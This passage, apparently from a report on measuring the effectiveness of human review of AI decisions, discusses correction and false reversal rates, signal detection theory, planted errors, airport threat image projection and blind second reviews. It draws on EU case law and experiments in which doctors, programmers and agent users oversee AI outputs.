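EDPS says organisations shouldn't take these assumptions for granted, though it doesn't claim they are always false. When reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions and to oversee the system accordingly. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about each suspect, but they frequently followed the prediction.

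The EDPS paper is guidance and doesn't interpret the law. The EU's Court of Justice set a legal limit on renaming in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her her credit score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

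This mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The German court that referred the case worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

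The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. According to the extracts in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and treating the scoring as only a "preparatory act" would have risked letting companies get around Article 22. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) that the ruling has consequences far beyond credit scores.

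The ruling depends on how much the score influences the outcome, which can be hard for an outsider to prove. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), a Munich appeal court took the view that someone who invokes Article 22 to stop a credit agency from scoring them must show that a company's decision about them rested entirely or decisively on the score. A few months earlier, however, a lower court in Bayreuth had held in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that if a company pays for scores, courts should presume that the scores decisively influence its decisions unless there is evidence to the contrary.

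Regulators can sometimes get that evidence by examining the process. In 2025, Austria's data protection authority investigated an energy supplier that had confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The authority found that no human had been involved and that the supplier had relied on a credit agency's score, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The case would have been harder if an employee had clicked to confirm each rejection, because the authority would have had to work out whether the employee was making a decision or just passing on the score.

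## Counting errors corrected and errors introduced

Suppose the agency in the benefits example knows which 500 of the AI's 10,000 decisions were wrong. (In practice it would have to estimate the number, for example by having someone decide a sample of cases again.)

Every decision then falls into one of four groups:

| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | Left right | Made wrong |
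| AI was wrong | Corrected | Missed |

The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong AI decisions that are right after review. The false reversal rate, f, is the share of right AI decisions that are wrong after review. The AI's own error rate is e, which is 5% here. Suppose the desks have these results:

| | Desk A (two minutes) | Desk B (two days) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate (c) | 10% | 70% |
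| False reversal rate (f) | 1% | 2% |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 350 |
| Errors missed | 450 | 150 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 95 | 190 |
| Errors after review | 545 | 340 |
| Overrides | 145 | 540 |

Desk A leaves 45 more errors than the agency would have had with no review at all. Desk B's reviewers make twice as many mistakes of their own as Desk A's, but they correct seven times as many of the AI's. (The numbers are invented.)

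The false reversal rate is easy to confuse with the share of overrides that are mistakes. Desk A's false reversal rate is only 1%, but 66% of its overrides (95 of 145) are mistakes.

Both c and f should cover all the AI's decisions, including those nobody reviewed. When the agency raised its confidence threshold in the earlier example, reviewers still corrected two-thirds of the errors they saw, so a correction rate based only on reviewed cases would have stayed the same. But the share of all 500 errors that reviewers corrected fell from 56% to 32%.

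### When review does more good than harm

The errors left after review are the AI's errors that reviewers missed, plus the new ones they introduced:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

For Desk B, this is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 3.4%. Review helps if the result is lower than e, which means that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, or ec > (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by e and f gives:

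c / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of right AI decisions for every wrong one. At an error rate of 5% it is 19, so review corrects more errors than it introduces only if the correction rate is more than 19 times the false reversal rate. Desk B's correction rate is 35 times its false reversal rate, which is high enough, but Desk A's is only 10 times.

If a decision has only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or introduces one. Review then helps if more than half of the overrides are right. At Desk A, 34% are right, and at Desk B, 65% are. The agency could therefore find out whether a desk helps by checking only the decisions it changed. However, this wouldn't show how many errors the desk missed, so a desk that made a single override all year would pass if that override was right.

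Suppose Desk A's manager tells the reviewers to match Desk B's 540 overrides. They pick another 395 files at random from the 9,855 they had left alone and reverse the AI's decisions. About 18 of these decisions were wrong and 377 were right, so the number of errors rises from 545 to about 904. The two desks now have the same override rate, but Desk A leaves more than two and a half times as many errors as Desk B.

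Review that was useful can also become harmful when the AI improves. Suppose the AI's error rate falls to 1% while Desk B's reviewers work exactly as before. In 10,000 decisions, they correct 70 of the 100 wrong ones but change 198 of the 9,900 right ones to wrong ones. That leaves 228 errors, so review raises the error rate from 1% to 2.28%. With these values of c and f, Desk B introduces more errors than it corrects whenever the AI's error rate is below f / (c + f), or about 2.8%.

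Real reviewers might read less carefully once errors became rare, or they might learn to trust the AI more and overturn fewer correct decisions. The agency would therefore have to measure both rates again after each major change to the AI.

### Sensitivity and readiness to object

Reviewers can correct more errors by getting better at recognising them, or simply by objecting more often. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating the two with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for studying how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given how strong the evidence looks to them.

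In a simple model, a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each file and objects when it passes a threshold. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but a right decision about a family with an unusual income may look odd, and a wrong one may look ordinary. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors but also spoils more right decisions. To catch more errors without spoiling more right decisions, she needs better evidence or more skill, which would make wrong decisions easier to tell from right ones.

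The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and every objection reverses the decision, then:

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

threshold = −[z(c) + z(f)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A threshold of zero lies halfway between the two averages, and a higher threshold means the reviewer is more reluctant to object.

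| | z(c) | z(f) | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk A | −1.282 | −2.326 | 1.04 | 1.80 |
| Desk B | 0.524 | −2.054 | 2.58 | 0.76 |

Desk B is much better than Desk A at telling wrong decisions from right ones, and it also objects more readily. The difference in sensitivity matters more. If Desk A's manager told the reviewers to be more vigilant, they could catch 70% of the errors only by also reversing about 30% of the right decisions, which would leave roughly 3,000 errors. With their present sensitivity, they would do best to object only in the most glaring cases. That would still leave about 499 errors, so the agency would gain almost nothing from employing them.

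Desk B could reduce its total errors by objecting less often. With the best threshold, its correction rate would fall from 70% to 56%, but its false reversal rate would fall from 2% to about 0.75%, leaving roughly 290 errors instead of 340. If the AI's error rate then fell to 1%, the reviewers would need to object even less often. At the new best threshold, they would correct only 31% of the AI's errors but leave about 80 errors in total, compared with 228 if they kept their current threshold. A falling correction rate can therefore mean that reviewers have adapted well to a better AI, or that they have stopped reading the files.

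These calculations assume that the reviewers' sensitivity stays the same. That may be optimistic, because a better AI may make fewer obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones.

Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair decisions, which requires someone to choose a standard of fairness. A set of refusals might be fair if fairness means treating people with the same income alike, but unfair if fairness means refusing the same share of applicants in every group. Two reviewers who use different standards could disagree about which decisions are errors even if both have high sensitivity.

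An AI's advice can also change how much evidence people require. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people in the UK judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but the people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their thresholds were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people without AI help. The exploration tool had no significant effect on the threshold, but people who used it took 48.5 seconds per set, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

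A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so the result doesn't show whether recommendations make people more or less willing to overrule an AI. It does show that advice can change which mistakes people make even when the number of mistakes stays about the same. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but this goes rather far because the study tested members of the public on word puzzles.

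### Counting serious errors for more

At a benefits office, a similar shift could replace wrong awards with wrong refusals. The total number of errors would be the same, but more people would go without money they were owed. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight partly by the severity of the harm it prevents, so a count that treats all errors alike is incomplete.

The agency can give each error a weight. Suppose 400 of the AI's 500 errors are small mistakes in the amount, with a weight of 1, and the other 100 wrongly cut off someone's rent money, with a weight of 20. The total harm is 400 + 2,000 = 2,400. Desk B corrects 350 errors either way, but the result depends heavily on which ones:

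| Errors Desk B corrects | Correction rate | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 small, 100 serious | 70% | 94% |
| 330 small, 20 serious | 70% | 30% |

The errors that reviewers introduce need weights too. If half of Desk B's 190 new errors cut off someone's rent money, they add 1,995 to the total harm. That would cancel most of the benefit in the top row and make review far worse than no review in the bottom row.

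The weights are value judgments. Somebody has to decide that a missed rent payment is as bad as 20 small mistakes, and a charity that advises tenants might say 200. The agency should choose the weights before it sees the results, or it could pick weights that favour the desk it prefers. It should also publish the unweighted counts so readers can apply their own weights.

### Corrections that come too late

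The measures so far don't account for speed, so Desk B would get full credit for restoring a family's rent money after their eviction. The agency can fix this by counting a correction only if it takes effect while it can still help. That deadline may be tomorrow for a family whose rent is due, but months away for a small overpayment.

Some actions can't be corrected once they have happened. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that engineers can reset a test database, "but a sent message stays sent". If an AI agent tries to email a claimant's medical file to the wrong person, a reviewer can correct the error only before the email goes out. A reviewer who spots it an hour later hasn't corrected it, though she may prevent the next one.

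Suppose 100 of Desk B's 350 corrections come too late. Its correction rate falls from 70% to 50%, and 440 people are left with an error that nobody fixed in time. The desk still does better than no review, and would until 160 corrections were late. With 205 late corrections, it would do as badly as Desk A, assuming all of Desk A's corrections are on time.

Delay can also spoil correct decisions. If Desk B holds every decision until a reviewer has finished, correct awards arrive two days later too. Suppose 2% of the 9,310 correct decisions that the desk leaves alone arrive too late to help. These 186 cases count as errors introduced by review, because the claimants would have been better off without it. Even if every correction is on time, the total is now 526 errors, more than the AI's 500. The agency could avoid most of this harm by sending out awards immediately and reviewing them afterwards,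 at least where it can recover an overpayment.

As with the one-hour target, reviewers may neglect files that have already missed a strict deadline. The agency can reduce this problem by lowering the credit for a correction slightly each day instead of removing it all at the deadline. Under either rule, a fast review earns credit only if the decision is right.

### Decisions with more than two possible answers

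When an AI decides how much to pay someone, a reviewer can recognise that the amount is wrong and replace it with another wrong amount. Suppose Desk B's reviewers object to 400 of the AI's 500 errors but correct only 350 of them. The correction rate is still 70%, and the formula for the error rate after review still works, because it depends only on whether the final decision is right.

But the shortcuts based on overrides no longer work. Desk B now makes 590 overrides, of which 350 correct an error, 190 introduce one and 50 replace one error with another. Review can help even if fewer than half of the overrides are right, as long as corrections outnumber new errors. Sensitivity also has to be measured by the share of errors that reviewers objected to, which is 80%, because a reviewer can notice an error and still fail to correct it.

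For amounts and scores, the agency also needs to decide how close to the right answer a decision must be to count as correct. If the right award is $412 a week and a reviewer changes the AI's $300 to $410, it would make little sense to count this as a miss. Changing it to $380 is harder to classify, because the claimant is still underpaid, but by $32 a week instead of $112. One solution is to measure how far the decision is from the right answer before and after review.

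*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that used such a measure with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work that had a mark of 5 out of 10 but deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

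When the work deserved 8, the original mark was off by 3 points. The teachers' marks were off by 1.38 points on average if they thought a colleague had given the original mark and by 1.58 if they thought an AI had, so both groups removed roughly half of the error. Goulas and colleagues estimate by regression that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the work deserved 2, the label made no statistically significant difference.

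This was an easy test because the teachers also saw a list of which answers were correct. Every original mark was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would have changed a correct mark to a wrong one.

The average distance can be the same even when reviewers behave very differently. If half of the teachers fix a mark completely and the rest leave it alone, the average error falls by half, just as it would if every teacher moved the mark halfway to the correct one. The agency should therefore report the share of decisions that are right, within a stated margin, alongside the average distance.

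Some tasks have several acceptable answers, or none specified in advance. For these, the agency has to decide what counts as right before the review starts, or leave the cases out and report how many it left out. If a reviewer passes a case to a specialist, the agency should wait for the specialist's decision before adding the case to the table.

### Can people improve on the AI they review?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that the combination does worse than "either alone", which is a much stronger claim. If the AI alone is right 90% of the time and the person alone 70%, a pair that is right 80% of the time does worse than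 the AI but better than the person.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found that human oversight made an AI's decisions less accurate when the AI was performing well. They asked 48 participants, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but set its advice to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

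In the first ten recordings, the doctors' final answers were right 81% of the time, so review almost doubled the error rate, from 10% to 19%. Schlicker and colleagues don't report a false reversal rate for these recordings, but it must have been at least 9.5%. The doctors would have had to change that share of the AI's right answers to wrong ones even if they corrected none of its errors, and a larger share if they corrected any.

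The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so the correction rate for them is the share of final answers that were right, which was 58%. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and picture in these recordings as an extra clue that something had gone wrong. After the experiment, only six of the 48 doctors mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

Half of the doctors had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a step researchers often recommend to keep people thinking independently. It didn't help overall. In the last ten recordings, these doctors were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

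Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight might count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. The formula for when review helps uses only the first test. When the AI was less reliable, the doctors passed that test by doing better than the AI, but they failed the second because they did worse than those who answered first had done before seeing its advice. An agency that used to have caseworkers decide every claim should therefore also compare its results with what those caseworkers could do without the AI.

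Tiredness or practice could have affected the study's results, because the AI always got worse in the same order. The doctors were also limited to the recordings and a few facts about each patient. The researchers collected the data between October 2023 and May 2024, but the paper came out in November 2026. This delay matters less than it would in a test of a current product, because the researchers chose how often the AI was wrong.

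### Checking the work of AI agents

Reviewing an agent's work can be harder than reviewing a yes-or-no answer, since the mistake may be in any of dozens of steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the initial study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the error, but none of the six arrived at the right answer.

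The next study tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's general approach seemed reasonable, even though it had carried out one of the steps incorrectly.

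The last study compared the agent's full log alone to a new interface that combined the log with the checklist. Another 12 people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong.

| | Log alone | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
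| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the percentages, times and confidence ratings, and the counts are calculated from those figures. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. They caught exactly as many errors as before and were more confident about the ones they missed.

Half of the answers in this study were wrong, so review helped if c/f exceeded 1. If we treat every rejection as a reversal, people using the log alone had a ratio of 6.5. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19. We can't tell whether the new interface would meet that threshold, because 24 right answers are far too few to distinguish a false reversal rate of 1% from one of 5%. Experiments that include many wrong answers are efficient at measuring how many errors people catch,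 but they also need many right answers to show whether review would help with a mostly reliable AI.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured corrections as well as detection. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

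Of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect and a usable result, participants fixed 28, a correction rate of 39%. Most of them did check the code:

| How far participants got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

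Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. A company that only recorded whether people had tested the code would report 92%, more than twice the correction rate. In five cases, the participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

Participants' confidence ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

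The correction rate also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Two desks with equally good reviewers could therefore have very different correction rates if one gets harder cases. To compare them fairly, an agency would have to give both desks similar cases or compare results separately for each type of error. The correction rate was also higher for more skilled programmers, at 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

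These results give a correction rate without a matching false reversal rate, so they don't show whether review did more good than harm. They suggest that reviewers can improve, though. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and their correction rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Some participants may also have become suspicious. One said that failing a task made them think "there might be a trap in the questions".

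## Planted errors and blind second reviews

The researchers in these experiments could calculate a correction rate because they had chosen which answers would be wrong. An agency doesn't know which of its AI's decisions are wrong, but it can plant errors in the queue and see whether reviewers catch them, or have other people decide a sample of real cases again.

### How to plant an error

A planted error is a case with a known mistake that the agency puts among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. Ideally, the agency copies mistakes the AI has really made, in similar proportions. If it plants only mismatched birth dates, it won't learn whether reviewers notice a wrong income.

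People who plant errors to test reviewers can easily forget to include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI systems that review research. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different kinds of errors than AI systems do, but a test of a benefits desk could still overstate how many errors the staff catch if none of the planted errors were missing payslips.

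Reviewers may know that the agency plants errors, but they must not know which files contain them, so the planted files should come through the normal queue and look like any other. The agency scores each planted file by whether the reviewer reached the right decision, not just whether she objected.

Finally, the agency has to remove the planted error before it affects anyone. Suppose the agency takes a real claim that the AI granted and changes the decision to a refusal. If the reviewer approves the refusal, the software must stop the refusal letter and restore the original decision. Someone should then review the original decision, because the reviewer saw only the altered version. Using an invented claimant avoids the risk of wrongly refusing a real person, but the reviewer then can't check the claim by phoning an employer.

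### False bombs in real bags

Many airports test their security screeners this way, using threat image projection. The software adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few of the projected threats.

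These scores may not mean much, because some projected threats are much easier to see than others. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined four years of results from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. They split each screener's results in two and checked how closely the halves agreed.

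About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the individual. Reaching 0.9 would have taken between 357 and 728 projected threats per screener, depending on the half-year. The required number rose as the average detection rate improved, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish between good screeners.

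A review desk would collect these results slowly. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each file completes about 30 a day. If 2% of the files contain planted errors, she will need about eight months to see 100 such files. The agency could score the desk as a whole much sooner.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more projected threats also did better in these tests. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% chance of finding it to roughly 85%.

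Screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so detecting 90% of projected threats doesn't mean finding 90% of real bombs. Some projections look artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimate that poor alignment affects almost one image in six, but fixing it would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

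These scores also omit false alarms. A screener who rejected every bag would detect 100% of the projected threats. The airport's system did count rejected bags without a projection, but many of those rejections were justified, for example because a bag contained too much liquid. Some other systems show complete recorded images of bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure false alarms. A benefits agency could mix in files with decisions it has carefully confirmed are right, and use them to estimate the false reversal rate.

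### Do planted errors make reviewers better?

Planted errors can also improve detection, at least of similar errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people looked for rare letters among similar shapes. The experimenters sometimes added probes, which were extra trials that contained a target.

In the last experiment, people searched for either a T or an O, and one of these letters appeared in 80% of the probes. The probes raised detection of that letter from 70.5% to 78.9% in the ordinary trials. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which wasn't statistically significant. Planting hundreds of wrong birth dates might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a wrong income.

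The evidence from real work is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates in airports with threat image projection than in those without it. But in breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with known cases inserted was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same pattern in searches for letters, driving hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer in mammograms. Trained radiologists and airport security officers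 are also more likely to miss rare targets.

The chance of spotting a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is, rather than how rare targets are overall. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An AI that is wrong in 5% of cases may still make some kinds of mistake only once in several thousand cases.

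One possible explanation is that people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they press the button too soon. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* describes an experiment in which the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. In later research, this option made only a marginal difference when the task was hard. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention.

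*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became considerably more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The true effect may be smaller than the pooled average, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked enough data to be included.

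As with Desk B, objecting less often can be the right response when errors become rare. But it is dangerous when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a missed bomb.

The effect may also be weaker in actual reviews than in a laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they were right, presumably because the feedback kept them aware of how rare targets were. Reviewers seldom get such feedback. In some experiments where people sorted items without feedback, the effect reversed, and they counted more items as targets when targets became rare. A reviewer who never learns whether she was right could therefore start objecting to sound decisions as the AI improves.

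(Becker and colleagues still recommend telling people when they miss a planted target. Feedback on planted targets alone makes targets seem more common, whereas feedback on every case makes them seem rare.)

### Tests that contain too many errors

A training day on which half the files are wrong will probably make reviewers look better than they are. In the 2005 experiment, people found 93% of the targets when half the images contained one, but only 70% when 1% did. An agency that reported the first figure as its staff's everyday performance would overstate that performance by 23 percentage points.

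The same could happen at Desk B, which corrects 70% of errors and reverses 2% of right decisions. Suppose its reviewers take a test in which half of the files are wrong and, to make as few mistakes as possible, adjust how readily they object. With the same sensitivity, they would correct about 90% of the errors but also reverse about 10% of the right decisions. If the agency reported only the errors they caught, the desk would seem to have improved by 20 percentage points, although its reviewers were no more skilled.

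Planting a few errors all year round causes less distortion. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the agency plants errors in another 2%, reviewers will see errors in 7% of cases instead of 5%. If the AI is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the same 2% will make errors about 20 times as common. The score can still be a fair measure of how reviewers perform while the planting continues, but not of how they would perform without it.

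### Reviewing a highly reliable AI

Reviewers of a very reliable AI may miss its rare errors and overturn too many of its correct decisions. Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2025 paper on highly reliable decision aids. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on that paper, offers three explanations. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it. They underestimate the AI's accuracy, even after seeing the figures, and they trust human judgment more than a machine's.

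The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, fits this account. It reports substantial losses when the AI alone outperformed the person alone, and gains when the person was better. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest short of the best possible level when the decision aid was most reliable.

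### Comparing overrides with the AI's error rate

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes ways to check whether people are effectively overseeing AI systems that write, defend and test software. One is to track the share of planted faults that reviewers catch over time. Another is to compare how often reviewers override the machine with its measured error rate. Ghanem argues that a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing.

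Comparing a desk's override rate with the AI's error rate can show that the desk is performing poorly. Reviewers have to override the AI to correct an error, so the correction rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. Desk A overrides 1.45% of decisions and the AI is wrong in 5%, so it can correct at most 29% of the errors. It actually corrects 10%. But the comparison can't show that a desk is performing well, because reviewers could match the AI's error rate by reversing decisions at random.

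The agency has to measure the AI's error rate, because reviewers may not notice when it changes. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, the system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, but when asked directly whether the system had changed, only 18 of the 48 doctors said it had become less reliable.

Ghanem also suggests dividing reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors planted independently of it. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the AI's own errors but only 15% of planted ones. The ratio is 2, so a test using only planted errors would understate the miss rate on the AI's own errors by half. Perhaps the AI's errors are subtler, or reviewers read its reasoning and adopt its assumptions. Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. To calculate the ratio, the agency has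 to measure how often reviewers miss the AI's own errors.

### Deciding cases again without seeing the answer

In a blind second review, someone makes a fresh decision on a sampled case without seeing what the AI or the first reviewer decided. The agency draws cases at random from all the AI's decisions, including any that nobody reviewed. It removes the earlier decisions, the first reviewer's notes and any letters that reveal the outcome from the file. The second reviewer then decides the claim from the evidence, and the agency compares that decision with the earlier ones.

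The second reviewer's decision serves as ground truth, meaning the best available judgment of whether a decision was right, made independently of the reviewer being measured. Showing the second reviewer the AI's answer would weaken that independence. In the two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged legal cases from testimony. Those who gave their verdict before seeing wrong AI advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice first. Seeing correct advice first made no significant difference in the second, larger experiment. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* similarly found that people matching faces did much worse when the AI's prediction was wrong.

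A second review is properly blind only if the reviewer can't see the AI's decision and works from the original documents. If the AI wrote the summary of the file and left out a payslip, a reviewer who relies on that summary will probably make the same mistake, even if the AI's decision has been removed.

The sample must include decisions that reviewers accepted as well as those they changed. Checking only Desk B's overrides would leave out the 150 errors it missed. The agency needs an estimate of that number to calculate the correction rate. These errors make up only 1.6% of the 9,460 decisions the desk accepted, so finding them takes a lot of work.

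### How many cases to decide again

Suppose the agency wants to estimate a correction rate of about 70% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of wrong decisions it needs is:

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / margin²

This gives 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05², or about 323 wrong decisions. But the agency doesn't know in advance which decisions are wrong, so it has to check many right ones to find them. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the agency needs 323 / 0.05, or roughly 6,500 random re-reviews, which would take about 1,600 hours at 15 minutes each. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the agency needs about 32,000 re-reviews, which would take about 8,000 hours.

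(These figures are for estimating how a desk performs in general. If the agency cares only about one batch of 10,000 decisions with 500 errors, it needs about 3,900 re-reviews, because the sample will include a large share of all the errors in the batch.)

With planted errors, the agency needs far fewer files because it already knows that every planted file contains an error. It can get the same statistical precision from 323 planted files, but this measures how well reviewers catch planted errors, and they may not catch the AI's own errors at the same rate.

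A rougher estimate may be good enough. A margin of 10 points requires only 81 wrong decisions, or about 1,600 re-reviews at a 5% error rate. That would easily distinguish Desk B's 70% from Desk A's 10%. The same sample would contain more than 1,500 right decisions, which the agency could use to estimate the false reversal rate.

The agency can also sample more heavily where errors are likely. In the earlier confidence-threshold example, software picked out 2,000 doubtful decisions, of which 420 were wrong. The agency could expect to find 323 errors by reviewing about 1,540 of these. It would still need a smaller sample of the other 8,000 decisions to account for errors the software didn't flag, and would have to weight each sampled case by the number of cases it represents.

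### When the second reviewer is wrong

Second reviewers make mistakes too, and even a few can badly distort the result. Suppose 1.6% of accepted decisions are wrong, each decision has two possible answers, and second reviewers choose the wrong one 3% of the time. For every 10,000 accepted decisions:

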